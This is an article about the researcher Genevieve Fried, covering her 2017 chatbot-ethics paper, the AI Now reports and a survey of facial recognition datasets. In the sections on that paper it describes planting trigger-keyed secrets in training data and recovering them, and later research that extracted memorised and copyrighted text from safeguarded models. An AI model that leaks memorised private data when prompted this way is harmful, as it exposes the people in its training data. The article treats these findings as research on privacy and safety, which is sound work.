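# Genevieve Fried: AI accountability research and work in the US Senate

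## Education, career and the 2017 paper on chatbot safety

Genevieve Fried is a researcher who trained in computer science and moved from machine learning into technology policy. She studied at McGill University in Montreal, worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, and in 2020 joined the office of US Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, to work on algorithmic accountability. This means making those who build or use an automated system answerable for its effects, through records, outside scrutiny and means of redress. In *Meet the Scholars 2020*, Fried (2020) cites MiDAS as a system that lacked all three. Michigan installed the software in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims, and by 2015 had used it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of residents. An internal review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found an error rate of 93%.

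Public information about her career comes mostly from short profiles that give few dates. TechCongress' *Genevieve Fried*, written by the fellowship programme that placed her in the Senate, lists a B.A. in computer science and political science with a focus on machine learning, and consecutive summers at Microsoft as a software developer and program manager. As an undergraduate, she worked in McGill's Reasoning and Learning Lab, an AI research group, and she managed it after graduating. Fried recalls joining an AI lab in her first year, when enthusiasm for the technology was rising fast and many people in the field believed it could improve any domain, including social ones. TechCongress' *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Scholars and Digital Service Fellows* (2020) credits her with "several years" as an AI researcher and lab manager, which presumably includes her time as a student.

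Fried then worked briefly as a policy researcher at Oxford University, though the profiles don't specify a unit. Dafoe (2018) thanks her for "comments, conversations, and related work" in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But he thanks some forty people, several from outside Oxford, so the acknowledgement doesn't show who employed her.

From Oxford she went to AI Now, a research institute that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded to study the social implications of AI. New York University celebrated its launch in November 2017, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes. Fried studied algorithms in housing, education and criminal justice there, worked closely with the law and policy team, and co-wrote the institute's 2018 and 2019 reports. A Notre Dame Law School poster (2020) for an event on 18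 March 2020 lists her as a "Technology Fellow" at AI Now. In May 2020 Fried argued, with McElroy and Whittaker in the *Boston Review*, that property technology was strengthening landlords against tenants during the pandemic. By 6 November she was a researcher in Coons's office, according to the speakers' list for the University of Notre Dame's *Technology Ethics Conference 2020* (2020).

### The 2017 paper and how a chatbot learns to imitate

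Fried's earliest known publication, *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), dates from her years at McGill. It surveys what could go wrong with chatbots and uses small experiments to illustrate the problems. Its seven authors were Peter Henderson, Koustuv Sinha, Nicolas Angelard-Gontier, Nan Rosemary Ke, Fried, Ryan Lowe and Joelle Pineau. Ke was at the École Polytechnique de Montréal and the other six were at McGill. The paper does not specify who did which part, so its claims belong to all seven. A version appeared in the proceedings of a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, and the paper is required reading for *Identity and Ethics*, a course at the University of Southern California.

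A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people. Some perform a task, such as technical support, and others just chat. Older systems followed rules that a programmer wrote. By 2017, much of the research had turned to systems that learn to converse entirely from examples, called training data. These are usually conversations between people, collected in the millions from sites such as Twitter and Reddit.

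The learning works roughly like this. The model receives the conversation so far, call it $c$, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the reply that a person actually gave, $w_1, \dots, w_n$, more probable. The usual quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, c)$$

summed over all the conversations in the collection. Nothing in this expression measures courtesy or truth. If someone on Twitter answered a question with a slur, then the slur is the correct answer as far as training is concerned, and the model moves towards it exactly as it would towards "thank you". Millions of exchanges are also too many to filter by hand. The authors' cautionary case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racial slurs. Such slurs were present in the content from which Tay had learned, and Microsoft took it offline.

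### Offensive language, in the data and out of the model

The researchers checked four standard datasets for this material using two existing programs, one that scores biased wording and one that flags hate speech and offensive language. The datasets were Twitter conversations, Reddit discussions of politics, film dialogue (the Cornell corpus), and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers then trained two chatbot models of the day, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter data, had them reply to conversations held back from training, and ran the same programs on the replies.

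| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit Politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Cornell film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu support chats | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED replies, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| HRED replies, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED replies, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |

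The lower half of the table shows how often two models produced offensive language under two methods of generating replies. A trained model supplies only probabilities, and someone has to choose a method for turning them into a sentence. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial replies at each step and returns the best finished one. Random sampling draws each word in proportion to its probability, so less likely wordings also turn up. With random sampling, both models produced offensive language at very nearly the rate of the Twitter data. With beam search, HRED produced about a nineteenth as much as it did with random sampling, and VHRED between a seventh and an eighth.

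The authors report these figures without discussing the gap. A likely reason is that the most probable reply tends to be bland, so beam search may have hidden what the models had learned without removing it. Anyone who tested HRED only with beam search would have thought it almost clean, but later changing one setting would have brought the Twitter rate back.

The absolute percentages are rough because the program that flagged hate speech did not account for context. In the Ubuntu chats it flagged "killing a process", a programmer's term for stopping a running program, and the researchers had to write a script to correct this. They noticed that error because it was absurd, but slang on Twitter or Reddit could cause errors that are harder to spot. For those datasets they relied on inspecting a subsample, where the classifier seemed to do fairly well. The contrast between beam search and random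 sampling is more reliable, since the same classifier scored the same models' replies both times.

### Gendered completions

Bias can also enter through a ready-made component. Many language systems of the period started from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and place words with similar uses close together. Earlier researchers had found gender stereotypes in a popular set called Word2Vec and had produced a "debiased" version. Henderson and his co-authors tested whether using this version led to less biased text.

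They trained one language model with each set of vectors on a billion-word benchmark dataset, a fixed collection of examples that researchers use to test and compare models. They then prompted each model with the names of 100 professions, 50 stereotypically male and 50 stereotypically female, drew 1,000 continuations for each, and counted the gendered words that followed.

After the stereotypically male professions, 75.5% of the gendered words were male with the ordinary vectors and 74.4% with the debiased ones. After the stereotypically female professions, the male share fell from 71.5% to 69.6%. The reported overall shift was about 1 to 2.5 points, although single words could shift much more ("evangelist" fell from about 83% male to 71%).

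Male words made up around seven in ten even after professions that people associate with women. The stereotype attached to a job made a difference of about four points, and the rest of the skew appeared whatever the job. That suggests most of it came from the billion words of text, which debiasing the vectors doesn't change. The experiment is small, but it is useful evidence against the idea that a developer can make a system fair by repairing one component.

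### Misspellings and paraphrases

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. Changes to an image can be invisible, but changes to text are visible, so the researchers used ones that a human reader would consider minor. They added, removed or replaced a single character, or paraphrased the sentence. They tested two versions of VHRED, one trained on Reddit discussions of film and the other on Reddit discussions of politics. For each version they took 20 base sentences and made 1,000 character edits and six paraphrases of each. They then measured how close in meaning the altered inputs were to the originals, and how close the new replies were to the old ones.

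On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the misspelled inputs to the film model scored 0.93 against the originals, but the replies scored only 0.67. For the politics model, the scores were 0.94 and 0.75. When told that the film *Inside Out* was really funny, the film model replied that it could not stop laughing. When the same remark had one letter missing from the title, it replied that it had not found the film funny.

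The paraphrase results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the politics model, similarity fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, and on one of the two other measures, the replies were closer to each other than the inputs were. The paper's printed example of a paraphrase also changes "Mad Max" to "Max Mad", which is more than a change of wording. Two people asked the same question about a film will give different answers, and without a baseline for how different, it is hard to say how much of the variation was a fault. The misspelling result depends less on a baseline, because a dropped letter gives no reason to reverse an opinion.

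### Ten secrets among ten thousand exchanges

The privacy experiment is the part of the 2017 paper that has held up best. The paper describes a hypothetical voice assistant in the home that overhears its owner reading out a password on the telephone. The question was whether a stranger could recover the password if the company later trained a model on the recording.

The researchers took 10,000 pairs of messages from the Ubuntu chats and added ten secrets, which made up less than 0.1% of the data. Each secret paired a five-word trigger with a hidden five-word answer. One condition used unique strings that occur in no vocabulary, another used ordinary English words, and the hardest used words already common in the chats. After training a simple model on the mixture, the researchers typed in the triggers. The model returned the hidden answers with nearly 100% accuracy in the easier conditions.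 Secrets made from the chats' own vocabulary stood out less from the surrounding text and were harder to recover.

An attacker in this set-up has to know the exact trigger, and a small model trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 pairs can easily memorise them. The paper limits the finding to "a small setting" and to models that generalise poorly or learn from badly filtered data. One might have hoped that larger models, trained on far more text, would stop memorising their training data.

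*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which attackers with no access to a model's internals extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. It reports that the amount attackers can extract rises with the size of the model and with how often a passage recurs in the data. Using specific prompts, researchers have also extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books almost verbatim from models with safeguards in place.

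The standard of proof has also risen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a model can produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because the passage was predictable or the prompt already contained it. The paper therefore counts a passage as extracted only if the model was much more likely to produce it than would be expected from similar text the model never saw. The 2017 experiment had no such control group, but it hardly needed one for the unique strings, because a model could not produce five invented strings from general knowledge of English.

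As remedies, the paper suggests automatically anonymising the training data and using differential privacy, a family of methods that mathematically limit how much any one record can influence the trained model.

### Safety as the avoidance of accidents

The paper's section on safety, which contains no experiment, takes its approach from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. That paper concentrated on accidents, or "unintended or harmful behaviour resulting from poor design", so the approach mostly leaves out deliberate misuse. Henderson and his co-authors count a chatbot's behaviour as safe if it has no offensive or harmful effects on the person in the conversation, and they add that the definition may change with the application.

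They ask for three things. The first is a guarantee of performance, since models that generate language were hard to train stably and could become incoherent. The second is a properly specified objective, tight enough to confine a bot to safe behaviour. A support bot's objective can be to solve the user's problem in the fewest turns, but nobody had a good measure of success for a bot that merely chats. The third is interpretability, which means being able to find out why a system produced a given reply, along with some means for a human to step in.

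The need for these depends on the setting. A medical chatbot (researchers had already tried one for diabetes) has to give accurate advice and break bad news decently. An assistant in a car shouldn't tell the driver to turn sharply left at speed or startle them with a loud noise. The authors were especially concerned about people in distress, and named Woebot, a mental health support chatbot which potentially vulnerable people relied on. They wrote that such a system must recognise that a user is vulnerable, monitor that person's condition and act accordingly. They offered no method for meeting this demanding requirement, and none of their experiments involved users.

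They also doubted that anyone could promise complete safety, because that would take a complete definition of safety in dialogue. What they thought feasible was a conditional guarantee. Train a second model to detect unsafe replies, then put an upper limit on how often the chatbot produces a reply that the detector would flag. The authors leave the idea in words, but its strength and its weakness are easier to see written out. Let $F$ stand for a reply that the detector flags, $U$ for a reply that is in fact unsafe, and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, so that $P(F) \le \varepsilon$. Then

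$$P(U) = P(U \text{ and } F) + P(U \text{ and not } F) \le \varepsilon + P(U \text{ and not } F)$$

Engineers can reduce $\varepsilon$ by testing and filtering. The remaining term is the harm that the detector misses, and the guarantee sets no limit on it. The mistake that the paper's classifier made over "killing a process" was a false alarm, which in a live system would deny the user a harmless answer. Missing a harmful reply would instead add to the term that has no limit. The guarantee also holds only for conversations like those in the test, and the misspelling experiment showed that small changes to the input could move a model of that period off its usual replies.

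Still, an outsider can check a conditional guarantee. If a company states its detector, its limit and its test conversations, someone else could prove its claim wrong, which nobody can do with a bare assurance that a product is safe.

Systems that keep learning after release are harder to constrain. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to a reward, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. The authors warned that experimenting on real users in a medical setting or a moving car could be fatal. They suggested restricting which replies such a system may try and including penalties for unsafe behaviour in the reward, but conceded that both depend on being able to evaluate dialogue, which the field could not yet do.

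The lack of an agreed measure of a good conversation also makes it easy for researchers to publish flattering transcripts and leave out the others. Fried and her co-authors therefore ended by urging colleagues to release their code, trained models and training details, so that others could talk to the systems and judge for themselves. They put the code for their own experiments online as *EthicsInDialogue*.

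## The AI Now reports of 2018 and 2019

The 2017 paper asked researchers to open their chatbots to outside checks. The annual reports Fried later co-wrote at AI Now make a similar demand of companies and governments. Crawford and Whittaker led the institute from New York University, while Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. AI Now called itself the first university research centre to focus on AI's social significance. It also campaigned, and in 2018 it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and more than thirty other organisations in calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to government agencies.

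Fried is one of ten authors listed on *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) and one of sixteen listed on *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019). Both lists are almost alphabetical, apart from the two founders' names at the head of the 2018 list, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. The reports cover her subjects of housing, education and criminal justice, but nothing links a particular passage to her.

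### The accountability gap

Whittaker and colleagues base their 2018 argument on an "accountability gap" between the people who build and profit from AI systems and the people most likely to suffer when those systems fail. The builders and owners hold the code, data and contracts, while the people harmed may not know that software has judged them and can rarely afford a lawyer. They blame the gap on weak regulation, a few dominant companies with poor internal governance, and engineers who have little in common with the people their systems affect.

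Companies responded to this in 2018 by publishing ethics codes. Google published its code after employees protested against Project Maven, which applied the company's AI to drone surveillance for the Pentagon. The code ruled out technologies that contravene human rights law, but Google named no board to apply it. Journalists then revealed that the company was developing a censored search engine for China, work that its chief executive defended as "exploratory". Outsiders could point to the contradiction but had no power to act on it. AI Now Report 2018 objects to such codes mainly because the public can compare a decision with a promise only afterwards, and cannot reverse it. It also suggests that codes may help companies put off binding law.

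As further evidence, the report cites an experiment in which researchers told engineers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The engineers' decisions did not differ from those of a control group. This is decent evidence that a code on its own changes little, but it doesn't test the report's remedy, an enforced code.

### When fairness measures conflict

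The industry's other answer was mathematical. By the end of 2018 IBM, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all built tools to measure or reduce bias. Most research of this kind used one of three definitions of fairness:

- Anti-classification: the model makes no use of attributes such as race or gender, or of close proxies such as a postcode.
- Classification parity: error rates are equal across groups. A bank's model, for example, should wrongly refuse the same share of creditworthy Black applicants as of creditworthy white ones.
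- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group. Among defendants with the same risk score, the same proportion should go on to reoffend whatever their race.

Anti-classification can backfire. Women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk of reoffending there. Parity and calibration usually conflict. The report doesn't show why, but an example with invented figures can. In the example, 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B will. A tool rates each defendant as high or low risk and is perfectly calibrated, because in both groups 60% of those rated high and 10% of those rated low will reoffend.

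| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| Rated high risk and will not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Everyone who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of those people rated high risk | 64% | 10% |

Someone in group A who will never reoffend has a 64% chance of a high-risk rating, compared with 10% for such a person in group B. A calibrated tool cannot also have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate for both groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never errs. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, so somebody has to make a political decision about which kind of fairness matters more.

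Whittaker and colleagues add that a system can pass whichever test its makers choose and still be unjust because of how it is used. They imagine an accurate, "debiased" crime forecast that police use to harass communities of colour. In a real case, Boston's school district designed new start times with racial equity as one of its goals, but public anger stopped the plan. One objection was that lower-income parents often have jobs with rigid hours and may not be able to pay for extra childcare, which the designers had not properly considered. Whittaker and colleagues still think fairness measures can inform a debate about what a system should achieve, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof of safety.

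### Tammy Dobbs and the Arkansas algorithm

The report's clearest example of harm is an automated decision system that Arkansas used to ration home care. Such systems are software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a job. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, spends most of her waking hours in a wheelchair and has stiff hands. After she joined a state programme in 2008, a nurse assessed her and allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor used the new system, which allotted her 32. She received no explanation and had no chance to object.

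The software calculated the weekly hours from a questionnaire about a person's abilities and health. The questions included whether they needed help eating or using the bathroom (The Markup, 2020). Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, sued the state. The litigation revealed that the vendor's version had failed to account properly for diabetes. A separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy, Dobbs's condition.

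The plaintiffs said that the switch had cut their own hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tech Policy Press reports that the algorithm cut hours for nearly half of all recipients in the programme. The state replied that many people's hours had gone up, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Officials also credited the 2016 programme with clearing a waiting list of 554 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Lawmakers rebuff rules on care hours* (2018). The state had a serious defence, that it was sharing out limited care differently, but it should have made that case in public before the cuts began.

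In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given adequate public notice in 2016 (Associated Press, 2018). Whittaker and colleagues write that Legal Aid won a ruling that the programme was "erroneous and unconstitutional". That doesn't describe Griffen's order, which let the state use the algorithm again once it had adopted the rules properly.

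The state did that, starting with an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, though the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order by five votes to two. The department then invited comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Griffen let it use the algorithm again on 8 October 2018, when almost 2,400 applications were waiting. AI Now's report, published two months later, doesn't mention this.

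In January 2019 Arkansas moved to a different method, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care* by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. Many people lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid sued again, this time naming individual officials. In December 2022 it won in a federal appeals court on behalf of three clients, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court of Appeals* (2022) describes. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals. The two lawsuits won hearings, explanations and money, but didn't settle how much care a person like Dobbs should get.

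A fairness measure would not have protected her either, because an algorithm that cuts every group's care by the same proportion passes a parity test.

### Secrecy, supply chains and whistleblowers

Several of the ten recommendations of 2018 would have made the Arkansas errors easier to find. One recommends that companies selling software to government waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit, and that agencies require this before signing a contract. The report's best evidence for this comes from Houston, where a school district used a private company's software to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce the results, even though the district had all the underlying data. The teachers sued, and the company fought to keep its method secret. The judge found that using the system could violate the teachers'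 right to due process, and the district agreed in a settlement to stop using it.

Some vendors might raise their prices or refuse to bid, a drawback the report doesn't discuss. But it does say that in the lawsuits AI Now had studied, the vast majority of judges put constitutional or civil rights ahead of trade secrets. If so, a vendor that signs a waiver gives up a claim it would probably lose, and the people affected avoid a long court fight.

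Access to the software doesn't show how it was built. AI Now Report 2018 therefore calls for an account of the "full stack supply chain", which covers the origins and use of the training data, test data, models and other components over a product's life. In Arkansas, a record of which conditions the vendor's version counted might have exposed the diabetes error without a lawsuit. The account would also include energy use and the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. The report cites a map by Crawford and Vladan Joler that traces a single Amazon Echo from lithium mining in Bolivia to electronic waste in Ghana. These are serious matters, but an auditor checking a care formula doesn't need them, and combining everything into one demand makes it easier for a company to call it impractical.

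Some projects are never reviewed by an auditor or a judge. Much of the year's opposition to secretive projects had drawn on leaks to journalists, so *AI Now Report 2018* recommends that technology companies protect whistleblowers, conscientious objectors and employees who organise. Workers would have the right to know what they are building and to refuse without punishment. The recommendation's weakness is that it relies on the same companies whose voluntary promises the report had just dismissed.

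### From regulation to a ban

Facial recognition means matching a face image to a person. The reports treat affect recognition, software that claims to read emotions, personality or other inner states from a face, as a kind of facial recognition, but they object to the two for different reasons. They describe facial recognition as a risk even when it works, because people can't easily change their faces, and a match can link them to a credit score or a criminal record.

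The report argues that affect recognition has no sound scientific basis. Much of it relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that everyone's face shows a small set of basic emotions in the same way. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists have challenged the theory, and context and culture affect expression more than Ekman believed. If they are right, more photographs won't make the software reliable, because faces don't reliably show what a person feels. The report describes a system, considered by the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, that would monitor students through a webcam and report their emotions to the teacher. A student labelled angry would have no obvious way to disprove it.

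The 2018 report called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition and affect recognition, including a right for communities to reject them. The 2019 report called on regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions, such as whom to hire, what to charge for insurance, how much pain a patient is in and how well a student is doing. It asked governments and businesses to halt the use of facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. The distinction makes sense because research might show how to limit the harm of matching faces, but limiting the use of an invalid measurement can't make it valid. The change on facial recognition was smaller than it looks, since the body of the 2018 report already said that policymakers should not fund or further its deployment in public spaces.

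AI Now also changed its view of who would bring about reform between the two reports. The 2018 recommendations begin with government agencies, although the report praises the 20,000 Google employees who walked out that November. The 2019 report begins with tenants, students and workers who were demanding a halt to particular systems. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, one of the report's main findings was that pressure to set limits on AI had come primarily from community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, not from corporate ethics statements. AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* recounts that Brooklyn tenants who opposed their landlord's use of facial recognition spoke at the institute's symposium that year.

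Google's decision to let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees petitioned supports the finding. But AI Now belonged to the movement it was judging. Whittaker had helped organise the Google walkout, and the institute had joined the campaign against Amazon's sales to government. Protest also works best against a company that fears losing staff or customers. Arkansas's home-care recipients had no such leverage over the state and needed lawyers.

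### Sector regulators or a general AI body

The 2018 report's first recommendation was that governments regulate AI through the agencies that already oversee each field, with wider powers to audit and monitor. The report argued that health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards, and that a national AI safety body would struggle to acquire expertise in all of them. It cited the US agencies for aviation and highway safety as models.

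Home care illustrates this view. Judging the Arkansas formula required knowing what a day with cerebral palsy involves and how Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for help. Expertise in machine learning would have added little. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program and three other organisations announced a lawsuit against Nebraska over another algorithm that they say cuts home care for many people. The law professor Jennifer Oliva wants regulators to require safety checks before health insurers use AI to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026).

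Expert agencies don't always protect people, though. When Arkansas asked the federal Medicaid agency whether it could go back to letting nurses decide, an official said no, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The United States already had a highway safety agency when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian near Phoenix in March 2018. Whittaker and colleagues themselves describe that death as evidence of a regulatory gap.

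General-purpose models create a harder problem, which there was little reason to consider in 2018, when most systems in use did one job. Hospitals, schools, banks and police forces can now all build on the same model. If it has a defect, each regulator deals with the consequences separately, and none has authority over the company that could fix it. Some dangers, such as models helping people break into computer systems, don't belong to any one sector. AI Now's demand for a full supply-chain account faces the same difficulty. A health regulator is badly placed to demand training records from a company that sells no health products, but a general AI body could do so.

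The European Union's 2024 AI Act combines the two approaches. It regulates many systems according to their use and places separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. These providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Medical and transport regulators can still do their own work. AI Now was right that a general body can't replace sector agencies, but that isn't a reason to have no general body.

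The Act's ban on emotion recognition is narrower than the one the 2019 report proposed. It prohibits systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Insurers and police may still use such systems, but the Act classes them as high-risk and sets requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act also doesn't count pain as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover software said to detect a patient's pain from their face, which Crawford and colleagues wanted to ban.

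The Act might not have covered the Arkansas algorithm. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and a fixed formula for turning a questionnaire into hours of care may well be such a program. Whittaker and colleagues wanted regulation to be based on how a system is used rather than on the technology inside it. Under that approach, a welfare regulator could have examined the formula without first deciding whether it was AI.

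## The survey of facial recognition datasets with Deborah Raji

When AI Now called for a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings, researchers were reporting almost perfect scores for the technology, but police trials kept failing. Fried studied this mismatch with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a technology fellow at AI Now from October 2019 to October 2020. Raji had trained as a robotics engineer at the University of Toronto and had already written an audit of commercial face-analysis products with Joy Buolamwini.

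*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) opens with conflicting figures on the accuracy of facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software, had announced a failure rate of 0.2%, a twentyfold improvement between 2014 and 2018. Yet a 2019 report found that 81% of the suspects flagged by the London police's system were the wrong people, and New York's transit authority abandoned a pilot that had identified nobody correctly. Raji and Fried suspected that the tests were too narrow to predict how a system would perform in use, so they examined the datasets used in the tests.

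Fried and Raji surveyed 133 datasets created between 1976 and 2019, with 145,143,610 images of 17,733,157 people. The previous survey, from 2012, had covered 41 datasets. They use the term "facial processing technology" for four tasks: finding a face in an image, checking whether two images show the same person, searching for a person among many, and assigning traits such as age or expression. They included only flat still photographs in datasets available online, because most commercial products work from such images. This excludes video, 3-D scans, infrared images, sketches and pictures of whole bodies. It also excludes the private collections of companies such as Facebook, so the survey probably understates how many faces the industry has gathered.

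### From photo shoots to the Web

The first of the survey's four periods begins in 1964, when the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe tried to match a suspect's photograph to a book of mugshots. An undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the work. Bledsoe described each face by the distances between its features, and his computer could process about 40 pictures an hour. Computing power was scarce, and so was data, because researchers had to hire models and photographers, control the lighting and mark the features by hand.

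The second period starts in 1996 with the Face Recognition Technology database, or FERET. Officials had realised that faces, unlike fingerprints, could be used to identify people without their participation. The Department of Defense and NIST spent $6.5 million on FERET, which grew over 15 photography sessions to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Commercial products followed, and NIST began testing them in 2000. These products could still fail when the lighting changed or when someone wore a scarf or glasses.

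Researchers wanted more natural pictures, and in 2007 Labeled Faces in the Wild supplied more than 13,000 from the Web. Its success began the third period, in which other teams collected faces from Google, Flickr and YouTube. Some used footage from cameras in a café, on a campus or in a public square. The pictures were realistic, but the algorithms of the time performed poorly on them.

Facebook's DeepFace model changed that in 2014. It used deep learning, a method based on neural networks with many layers, and Facebook trained it on four million images of more than 4,000 of the site's users. It scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and cut the previous best system's error by 27%. Deep learning needs a lot of data, so datasets grew.

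| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Images in the largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 14,126 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 121,589 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 750,000 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 50,000,000 |

Photo shoots with the subjects' consent supplied all the data in the first period and 8.7% in the last, according to the newsletter The Hustle. For NIST's test in 2000, the organisers briefed unpaid volunteers and got their consent. People whose pictures came from a web search usually didn't know they were in a dataset. The makers of LFW+, a later dataset, searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to find more young faces, and there is no sign that they asked any parents.

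Checking and labelling also got worse. CelebA, a dataset of celebrities, has forty yes-or-no labels per image, including "chubby", "big nose" and "attractive", which different people would apply differently. Raji and Fried found datasets whose websites and papers gave different numbers of images. Some datasets consist of links, which stop working over time, so two teams using the same dataset may test on different pictures. Many early datasets came with a warning about which groups they lacked. The Web collections over-represented the faces found in Western media, and their size made the imbalance hard to measure.

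The move to Web photographs had benefits. They showed more kinds of people at far lower cost, and tests on studio portraits reveal little about how a system performs on a badly lit street. Earlier datasets also had a mixed record on consent. NIST's tests drew on a US archive of Mexican visa photographs, and other government datasets used mugshots. NIST still produced some of the most thorough documentation in the survey, which shows that an organisation can keep good records of images even when their subjects had little say in their use.

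### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong alerts

Two numbers describe how often a matching system fails. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects:

$$\text{FMR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{FNMR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

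$FP$ is the number of comparisons between different people that the system gets wrong, and $TN$ is the number it gets right. $FN$ and $TP$ are the same counts for comparisons of a person with themselves.

The chance that an alert is wrong depends on how many wanted people walk past, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 0.4% and a false non-match rate of 10%, and 10 of the 10,000 people who pass its camera are wanted. It would flag about 40 of the 9,990 people who are not wanted and 9 of the 10 who are, so 40 of its 49 alerts, or about 82%, would be wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were wanted, it would produce 36 false alerts and 900 true ones, and under 4% would be wrong.

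A low failure rate at NIST and a figure of 81% in London can therefore both be correct, although Raji and Fried present such results as a contradiction. Part of the gap is arithmetic and would remain even if the benchmark photographs perfectly resembled images captured on the street.

The example also simplifies in the vendor's favour. It treats 0.4% as the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off any alert, but a real system compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. If the list had 18,000 people and the comparisons were independent, even a system with a false match rate of one in 100,000 comparisons would flag about one innocent passer-by in six.

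The rates also depend on how high a similarity score two faces need before the software declares a match. In the example, raising this threshold might cut false matches to 0.01% but increase missed matches to 30%, so the system would produce about one false alert and seven true ones. A vendor could accurately advertise the false match rate of 0.01% from the high threshold and the missed match rate of 10% from the low one, even though no customer could get both rates at once.

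Raji and Fried accuse Amazon of exploiting this. After Raji and Buolamwini's audit found that Amazon's product performed poorly on some demographic groups, the company retested it at a higher threshold and claimed better results, although its police clients were using the much lower default. Raji was a party to this dispute, but the criticism doesn't depend on Amazon's motives, because results at one threshold don't show how the product performs at the one police use.

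The paper suggests reporting results either at a fixed threshold or as a summary measure across all thresholds. The fixed threshold is more useful to a police force, provided it is the one officers will use, because the summary measure includes thresholds that no force would choose.

### Problems in the survey's own figures

A single NIST dataset supplies 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people counted in the survey, or 81%. The paper attributes the 14.4 million both to NIST's 2013 test and to its later, continuing one. In either case the images are the government's, so the 17.7 million is not a count of people whose pictures researchers took from the Web. The other datasets add up to about 3.3 million people, but the number of distinct people is probably lower, because some datasets reuse images from older ones and the same celebrities appear in several.

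The dataset counts for the four periods add up to 120, not 133. For the last period, the paper gives an average of 75,726 people per dataset and a maximum of 14.4 million. The largest dataset alone would bring the average for the period's 45 datasets to at least 320,000, so the average must leave it out. The five datasets in the first period average 2,032 images, or 10,160 in all, but the largest supposedly has 14,126. That is the figure for FERET, which belongs to the second period.

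The overall averages of 1,262,118 images and 159,758 people per dataset appear to be calculated from 115 and 111 datasets respectively, so Raji and Fried presumably lacked counts for the rest. They don't explain this, though their paper criticises others for inconsistent reporting.

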